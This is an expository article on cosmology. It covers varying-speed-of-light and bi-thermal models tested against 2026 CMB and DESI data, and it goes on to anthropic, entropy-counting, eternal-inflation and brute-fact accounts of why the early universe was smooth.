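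Magueijo and Moffat (2007), in *Comments on "Note on varying speed of light theories"*, answer Ellis by comparing the speed of light, c, to the acceleration of gravity. If people still measured time with a standard pendulum, the acceleration of gravity would be constant by definition. Physicists use other clocks, by which it varies, because Newton's laws are then simpler. Magueijo and Moffat argue that physicists should likewise choose units in which c varies if that makes a theory's equations simplest.

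This defends the choice of units, but a theory still needs a difference that a change of units cannot remove. Magueijo and Moffat's best example is a bimetric theory, which has one metric (the rule for intervals of space and time) for matter and another for gravity. Light can then travel faster than gravitational waves, and the ratio of the two speeds is a pure number that is the same in any coordinates. Ellis had himself cited a two-metric theory as a viable approach. His objection is therefore serious for theories that merely write c(t) into old equations, but the two sides agree that at least this kind of VSL makes physical sense. The argument of Avelino and Martins doesn't apply to it either, since no choice of units can make two different speeds equal.

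### A definite tilt

Afshordi and Magueijo (2016), in *The critical geometry of a thermal Big Bang*, used a bimetric theory to supply the missing seeds. In their model the universe is hot from the beginning, and the density variations start as thermal fluctuations. According to Magueijo's review *New varying speed of light theories*, this is hard because ordinary thermal noise has a spectral tilt n_s of 0, whereas the observed value is close to 1. A rapid fall in the speed of light, and of sound with it, raises the tilt. Each fluctuation oscillates as a sound wave until sound is too slow to cross it, and then it freezes. The faster the speed falls, the closer the tilt comes to 1.

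A field φ controls how much faster light is than gravity, through a function B(φ). Earlier models took B proportional to φⁿ with n near 2, and could produce any tilt slightly below 1 by adjusting n. Afshordi and Magueijo noticed that n = 2 is a special case. There the potential energy of the field is no longer a power of φ but the square of its logarithm, and the tilt drifts slowly with scale. Only one constant, B₀, is left to choose. To a first approximation,

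n_s = 1 − ½√(3/(B₀ρ)),

where ρ is the density, in suitable units, when fluctuations of a given length froze. The measured strength of the variations, 2.14 × 10⁻⁹ at one reference scale, requires B₀ρ to be about 583. The formula then gives 0.9641. A fuller version gives 0.96478, and the gap of 0.00064 between the two is the uncertainty that Afshordi and Magueijo quote. The Planck satellite's value at the time was 0.9667 ± 0.0040.

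The figure depends on further assumptions. It would be 0.95292 if the universe expanded during the change as a radiation-filled universe does, and 0.96838 if something reheated the universe by a factor of 10¹⁰ afterwards. Afshordi and Magueijo argue that their model leads to a different expansion and needs no reheating, since the universe is always hot.

They also predict that the running, the rate at which the tilt changes with scale, is −0.0018. They expect no primordial gravitational waves, because only matter gets the higher speed and the horizon problem remains unsolved for gravity. A follow-up, *Non-Gaussian Signatures of a Thermal Big Bang* (2021), calls the model "bi-thermal" and studies how far the model's fluctuations depart from a bell curve, which offers another test.

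The 2016 paper offers less explanation of why the universe is so uniform in the first place. Afshordi and Magueijo suggest that an earlier phase of varying c could have smoothed it or, citing Carroll, that the problem may be misguided. They leave a full treatment for later.

### The test of 2026

Afshordi also helped test the prediction. Cheslog, Finson and colleagues (2026) combined CMB data from Planck, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and the South Pole Telescope with galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum*. They compared the results with several models, including the bi-thermal one and Starobinsky inflation. The range for Starobinsky inflation covers 47 to 57 e-folds between when the observed fluctuations froze and when inflation ended.

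| Fit or model | Tilt n_s | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with standard neutrinos | 0.9737 ± 0.0027 | 0.0062 ± 0.0049 |
| Fit with dark energy that changes over time | 0.9702 ± 0.0029 | 0.0054 ± 0.0049 |
| Fit with neutrino properties left free | 0.9758 ± 0.0064 | 0.0080 ± 0.0064 |
| Bi-thermal model | 0.9648 ± 0.0006 | −0.0018 |
| Starobinsky inflation | 0.957 to 0.965 | −0.0009 to −0.0006 |

Under standard assumptions about neutrinos, the data disfavour both models at about 95 per cent confidence. These assumptions fix the total mass of the neutrinos and the amount of light, fast-moving particles in the early universe. Afshordi (2026), in *Sharper Eyes to see Universe's First Instant*, explains that both quantities affect the CMB in ways that can partly resemble a change in tilt. One reason not to fix them is that unknown light particles may exist. Another is that the data put the total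 neutrino mass below 0.056 electronvolts, which is in mild tension with laboratory experiments.

When Cheslog and colleagues leave both quantities free, the two models are allowed again because the error more than doubles. The central value moves slightly farther from the models' predictions, so this fit provides no positive support for either model. Both are also allowed if dark energy can change over time, and in that case the central value moves towards their predictions.

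The DESI distances are another source of doubt. According to *The spectrum of constraints from DESI and CMB data* (2025), adding them raises the tilt whichever CMB dataset they are combined with. The DESI and CMB data imply somewhat different expansion histories, and Kavli IPMU's *Shift in key cosmic inflation measurement could be a statistical artefact* (2026) describes research suggesting that this tension, rather than the early universe, may explain the increase.

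The higher tilt, if real, is a bigger problem for VSL than for inflation. Some inflation models, such as polynomial α-attractors, predict it. Their plateau flattens more gradually than Starobinsky's, which gives a tilt of about 0.968 to 0.974. Starobinsky inflation is harder to reconcile with the higher value. A period of unusually high pressure after inflation would raise its predicted tilt, but would also amplify short-wavelength gravitational waves. *Reheating matters* (Dorsch, Leão and colleagues, 2026) shows by calculation that, in the versions that best match the data, these waves would have carried too much energy when the first light nuclei formed. Versions that fit less well remain possible, and future gravitational-wave detectors could test many of them.

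Better measurements of the tilt could rule out both models but could hardly distinguish between them, because Starobinsky inflation with 57 e-folds predicts almost exactly the same tilt as the bi-thermal model. Measurements of primordial gravitational waves could distinguish between them, because Starobinsky inflation predicts a tensor-to-scalar ratio r of about 0.004, while the bi-thermal model predicts no such waves.

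Cheslog and colleagues also forecast how well future surveys could test the models with the neutrino properties left free. If the central values stay where they are, a survey like that of the Simons Observatory would exclude both models at about three standard deviations. The proposed CMB-HD survey would exclude every model they considered, including the inflationary ones, at six or more. The CMB-HD forecast relies heavily on the running, which is close to zero in all the models. The current best value of 0.008 is only slightly more than one standard deviation from zero and could easily shrink as the data improve.

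## Anthropic selection and special initial conditions

Inflation and a faster speed of light would both smooth a universe that began rough. Alternatively, most universes may stay rough and have nobody living in them. Collins and Hawking (1973) arrived at this idea in *Why is the universe isotropic?* after studying universes that are the same at every place but may expand differently in different directions. They found that the models that become isotropic (the same in every direction) in the infinite future have measure zero among all such models, just as a line has zero area on a page.

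### Isotropy as a condition for observers

Hawking (1974), in *The Anisotropy of the Universe at Large Times*, explains the result in terms of the escape rate, the slowest expansion that avoids a later collapse. Differences between directions fade only if the universe expands at very close to this rate. If it expands much faster, its matter soon becomes too thin to affect the expansion, and some of the differences then grow. If it expands much more slowly, it collapses before the differences have died away. When the temperature was 10¹⁰ K, reducing the expansion rate by one part in 10¹² would have made the universe start collapsing at 1/3000 of its present size, when its temperature was still 10,000 K.

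Galaxies and life need a universe that expands at close to the escape rate, which is just fast enough to avoid recollapse. In a universe that expands too fast, slightly dense regions keep expanding and never form bound systems, and one that expands too slowly recollapses before life can evolve. Collins and Hawking therefore answered the question "Why is the universe isotropic?" with "because we are here". They suggested that there are infinitely many universes with every possible beginning. Only those near the escape rate contain galaxies and observers, and these universes generally become isotropic.

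Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, argues that this should not be taken literally. Human existence did not make the universe isotropic, but it could explain why humans observe an isotropic one. That explanation requires the other universes to exist, and Aguirre (2001), in *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments*, stresses that it is not enough for them to be possible. Galaxies must also form only, or at least mostly, in the isotropic universes.

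The second requirement is doubtful. After Hawking's talk, the cosmologist Leonid Grishchuk objected that universes without lumps are a narrow class, and that including lumps might change the results drastically. Hawking agreed that they were only a subset, but said a single growing irregularity is enough to show that isotropy is unstable. His reply supports the instability result but not the selection argument, which requires galaxies to be rare in lumpy universes too.

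The instability result is limited because it concerns the infinite future, whereas observers live at a finite time, and because it leaves out a cosmological constant. If the constant is positive, almost all of these lump-free universes eventually become isotropic, by Wald's no-hair theorem. Barrow (1995), in *Why the universe is not anisotropic*, argues that these universes pose no problem. He proposes a physically realistic condition at the Planck time, the earliest moment at which known physics might apply, and calculates that temperature differences across large angles should now be about one part in a million. If he is right, universes without lumps need neither inflation nor selection to look isotropic. However, the horizon problem is about differences from place to place, which these models exclude from the start.

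### How much smoothness a galaxy needs

If selection explains the uniform sky, then observers must need a uniform region about as large as the one they see. A large galaxy contains about 10¹² solar masses, including its dark matter. Matter today has an average density ρ of about 4 × 10¹⁰ solar masses per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is a million parsecs, or 3.26 million light-years). The galaxy's matter therefore came from a ball of comoving radius

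R = (3M/4πρ)^(1/3) ≈ 1.8 megaparsecs,

or about 6 million light-years. The comoving horizon at last scattering was 900 million light-years, 150 times larger, so a single causal patch held enough matter for more than three million such galaxies. The need for one galaxy gives little reason for 10,000 patches to agree.

According to the formula for the comoving horizon, the matter now in the galaxy spanned more than one horizon until the universe was about ten years old. At the Planck temperature, its radius was about 2 × 10²⁶ horizon distances. Selection might therefore explain why a huge number of early regions matched, but only those whose matter ended up in the galaxy. These regions make up about one part in 4 × 10¹¹ of the volume now observable.

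Life may also need calm surroundings. Aguirre describes work by Max Tegmark and Martin Rees on the strength of the early density variations, which is about 10⁻⁵. Below about 10⁻⁶, gas in galaxies could not cool to form stars, and above about 10⁻⁴, galaxies would be so dense that passing stars would disrupt most planetary orbits. This is the best argument that observers need a smooth universe, but it assumes that the variations have the same strength everywhere, which is part of what needs explaining. A temperature difference of one per cent between two halves of the sky would have little effect on conditions on a planet.

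Aguirre adds that the limits hold only if nothing else changes. He constructed universes that begin cold, with fewer than about ten photons for each proton or neutron instead of two billion, as in ours. Stars like the Sun could apparently still form in these universes even if the strength of the variations and several other quantities differed from the observed values by orders of magnitude.

Peebles (2022), in *Anomalies in Physical Cosmology*, objects that the universe has far more than the anthropic condition requires. Life needs something like a galaxy to hold the debris of exploded stars, so that later stars and planets can form from it. The Milky Way alone has about 10¹¹ stars, and Peebles writes, "We have so many galaxies to spare." Observers should expect to see far fewer galaxies if universes with weaker density variations were more common, or a quiet region surrounded by violent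 mergers and collapses if universes with stronger variations were more common, but astronomers see neither.

The same objection applies to Ludwig Boltzmann's older proposal that the ordered universe is a chance fluctuation in a much larger one that is otherwise in equilibrium. Patel and Lineweaver (2017), in *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions*, point out that small fluctuations are exponentially more likely than large ones. The most likely fluctuation that contains observers would therefore be only as large as observers require. Richard Feynman concluded in 1963 that if Boltzmann were right, any newly observed part of the world should look disordered. Astronomers see new regions as the particle horizon grows, and these are as orderly as the old ones. An even smaller fluctuation could produce a lone brain with no evolutionary past, and such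 "Boltzmann brains" should greatly outnumber ordinary observers if the hypothesis is true.

*A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (Shimon, 2026) proposes a selection effect that does not depend on what life needs. Shimon suggests that the observable universe is a tiny part of a much larger and older spacetime, and that the cosmological constant prevents anyone from seeing beyond a fixed distance. In his example, density variations are weak on every scale within view and become strong only far outside it. Smooth patches are then common, so Feynman's objection does not apply. The greater age also gives light enough time to connect the whole sky. However, Shimon assumes these properties of the larger spacetime and does not try to explain them.

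### Counting possible histories

Roger Penrose measured how special the early universe was by its entropy, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. By Carroll's figures, the matter now in view had an early entropy of about 10⁸⁸, roughly the number of particles, and has about 10¹⁰³ today, mostly in the black holes at the centres of galaxies. If all the matter were in a single black hole, its entropy would be about 10¹²². Because entropy is a logarithm, a state picked at random would be as orderly as the early universe only about once in 10^(10¹²²) tries.

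An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to count the states of quantum gravity. Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, instead count histories that obey classical general relativity. They use the canonical measure, which Gary Gibbons, Hawking and John Stewart derived from the one physicists use for gases. Carroll and Tam treat each density variation as a sum of waves. While a wave is longer than the Hubble radius and radiation dominates, its strength has a constant part and a part that fades as 1/η³, where η is again the sum of dt/a since the Big Bang. Under this measure, all values of the two parts are equally likely.

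Suppose that a wave has to be weaker than some limit at time η. The later that time is, the stronger the fading part could have been at the start, so the number of allowed histories grows as η³ times the square of the limit. Carroll and Tam compare two conditions. The first is that the wave was weaker than 1 when the temperature was 10¹⁶ GeV, about when they assume inflation ended. The second is that it was weaker than 10⁻⁵ when matter and radiation had equal densities, somewhat before last scattering. Between those times η grew about 10²⁵-fold, and with their rounding the ratio is

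(η_early/η_late)³ × 1²/(10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁶.

At the later time, the region now in view was about 100 Hubble radii across, which gives 100³, or a million, independent waves. The condition must hold for every wave, so the fraction is 10⁻⁶⁶ to the power of a million, or 10^(−6.6 × 10⁷). Carroll later quoted the same figure for histories that were smooth at last scattering. Including shorter waves would make the fraction even smaller. Nearly all histories that are smooth at the later time were therefore very uneven earlier and happened to smooth out.

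Carroll and Tam argue that inflation cannot change this, because of Liouville's theorem. If the laws of physics are reversible, each state has exactly one past and one future, and the volume that a set of states occupies in the canonical measure never changes. One can therefore measure the set of universes like ours at a late time, without knowing about the early universe. New physics at early times can change which beginnings lead to such a universe, but not how large a share they make up. Inflation may still help, because it lets the observable universe grow from a far smaller smooth patch, which may be easier to produce under some future theory of initial conditions.

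Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, notes that ekpyrotic models avoid one form of the entropy objection because they do not start from a singularity, where one would expect very high entropy. Liouville's theorem still applies to them if their laws are reversible. A theory with a varying speed of light might avoid that constraint. Carroll and Tam allow that laws which change over time could turn an ordinary early state into a special later one, and in Albrecht and Magueijo's theory energy is not conserved while c falls.

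### Doubts about the measure

The estimate matters only if the canonical measure is relevant to what one should expect. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, doubt that it is. One reason is that the universe, unlike a gas in a box, has not had time to reach equilibrium on large scales. Patel and Lineweaver add that an initial state has had no time at all to do so. The estimate also depends on how many waves one includes and what counts as nearly uniform.

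Schiffrin and Wald also object to reasoning backwards from the present, and Carroll himself gives an example of how this fails. Most of the microscopic histories that lead to a half-melted ice cube in a glass begin with plain liquid water, yet everyone assumes that the cube used to be larger. Similarly, a count of histories that are smooth at last scattering is a poor guide to what came before. Carroll accepts this, and does not believe that the universe was picked at random or began rough. He uses the count to show how much cosmologists assume when they take the early universe to have been smooth.

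Even for perfectly uniform universes, the measure has given contradictory results. Gibbons and Turok (2006), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, found that the probability of N e-folds of inflation is about e^(−3N), or 10⁻⁷⁸ for 60 e-folds. Carroll and Tam found that inflation could be very likely. Curiel (2015), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, uses the disagreement to illustrate the trouble with such calculations. The total measure is infinite because of universes that are almost exactly flat. Gibbons and Turok discarded those universes, while Carroll and Tam kept only those. Carroll has since said that their original method was faulty because the result depended on when they applied it. With a corrected method, the likely amount of inflation varies greatly with the shape of the inflaton's potential.

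The count of lumpy histories avoids this infinity, but a universe's roughness has no upper limit. Carroll and Tam therefore compare two finite sets of histories and do not give the share of all universes that are smooth.

### Eternal inflation and selection

A rare beginning may not matter if it leads to enough universes. In many models, inflation always continues somewhere. Some regions stop inflating and become "pocket universes", while the space between them keeps growing and produces more. This process, called eternal inflation, would supply the many universes that Collins and Hawking had to assume. It also weakens the objection based on the size of a galaxy, because the inflation that creates the conditions for one galaxy also smooths a vast region around it.

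*Observational Consequences of a Landscape* (Freivogel, Kleban and colleagues, 2006) calculates how much inflation is needed for observers to exist. In its model, each pocket universe begins as a bubble in a false vacuum. The bubble forms with a very smooth interior but strong negative (open) curvature, and without enough inflation it would expand too fast for galaxies to form. Galaxies can form only if curvature's share of the energy budget at last scattering is less than 5/3 of the density contrast of galaxy-sized lumps, a contrast that was then about one part in a thousand. Under standard assumptions about inflation, this requires at least 59.5 e-folds. If dwarf galaxies are enough for observers, the minimum is about one e-fold lower.

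The observed universe is flatter than this. With the minimum amount of inflation, curvature would by now outweigh matter, but measurements put its share below about one per cent, which requires 62 e-folds. Weinberg (2009), in *Asymptotically Safe Inflation*, found it hard to see an anthropic reason for so much flatness. His objection resembles Peebles's complaint about excess, but here the excess is only 2.5 e-folds. Freivogel and colleagues estimated from a crude model of the potential that the probability of N e-folds falls as 1/N⁴. On that estimate, (59.5/62)³, or 88 per cent, of the pockets with at least 59.5 e-folds have more than 62. Guth and Nomura (2012), in *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*, use a similar gap of 3 e-folds. Tighter limits on curvature make little difference, since each halving of the limit raises the required number by only 0.35 e-folds.

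Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, reports that closed curvature of even one part in 10,000 would rule out most versions of eternal inflation, because bubble universes have open curvature.

The anthropic argument is weakest in how observers are counted. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many pockets and infinitely many observers, so the share who see a given thing depends on the order in which one counts them. Aguirre explains that the whole spacetime may have no natural starting time, and that a surface chosen as the start can cross one pocket, many or none. Shimon notes that the counting rules now in use give widely different predictions. Freivogel and colleagues set the problem aside and ignore how much volume each pocket produces. That choice matters because each extra e-fold multiplies volume by e³, or about 20. If pockets were weighted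 by volume, 2.5 more e-folds would give a pocket 1,800 times the weight, which would overwhelm the 1/N⁴ law. Long inflation would then be typical, and the anthropic minimum would explain nothing.

### Initial conditions as a brute fact

One can also leave the smoothness unexplained. Wolf and Duerr (2023), in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, quote Guth and Albrecht. Guth conceded that the horizon problem does not make the Big Bang theory inconsistent with itself or with observation, since the theory assumes a uniform start. Albrecht noted that physicists usually choose initial conditions to fit the case at hand, and that with suitable ones the standard equations describe the universe perfectly well.

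Roush considers a similar defence based on cards. A royal flush is no less likely than any particular worthless hand, so an unlikely set of initial conditions need not be surprising. She replies that physicists aim to explain basic and universal features, whether or not they are improbable. Nobody expects physicists to explain the angle at which someone throws a ball, but a slightly different angle would only slightly change where the ball lands. In cases of fine-tuning, a tiny change in the initial conditions produces a completely different kind of universe, which Roush takes as a sign that something is missing. She adds that earlier physicists could only measure the gas constant, which statistical mechanics later explained.

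Wolf and Duerr offer a criterion for fine-tuning that needs no measure, adapted from the philosopher Dan Baras. A fact is fine-tuned if it belongs to a type that background knowledge gives us reason not to expect. Other things being equal, a theory that explains such a fact deserves more work than one that does not. For the horizon problem, they say that nobody would expect regions without a shared past to have the same properties.

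That step is open to Carroll's objection that it gives no reason to expect a mismatch, and to Goldstein's example of the boxes of gas. The case is stronger if the background knowledge includes gravity's tendency to make matter clump. Wolf and Duerr's other example is also stronger. The density variations form patterns wider than the horizon at last scattering, which a merely uniform start would not produce. Someone who accepts brute facts would have to add these patterns to the initial conditions as well.

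Wolf and Duerr use the criterion to judge which theories are worth pursuing, and do not claim that an explanation must exist. They argue that inflation deserves the attention it has received because it replaces a strange starting state with a fairly ordinary kind of field and led to testable predictions about the density variations. The assumption of a special beginning has led to no further predictions.
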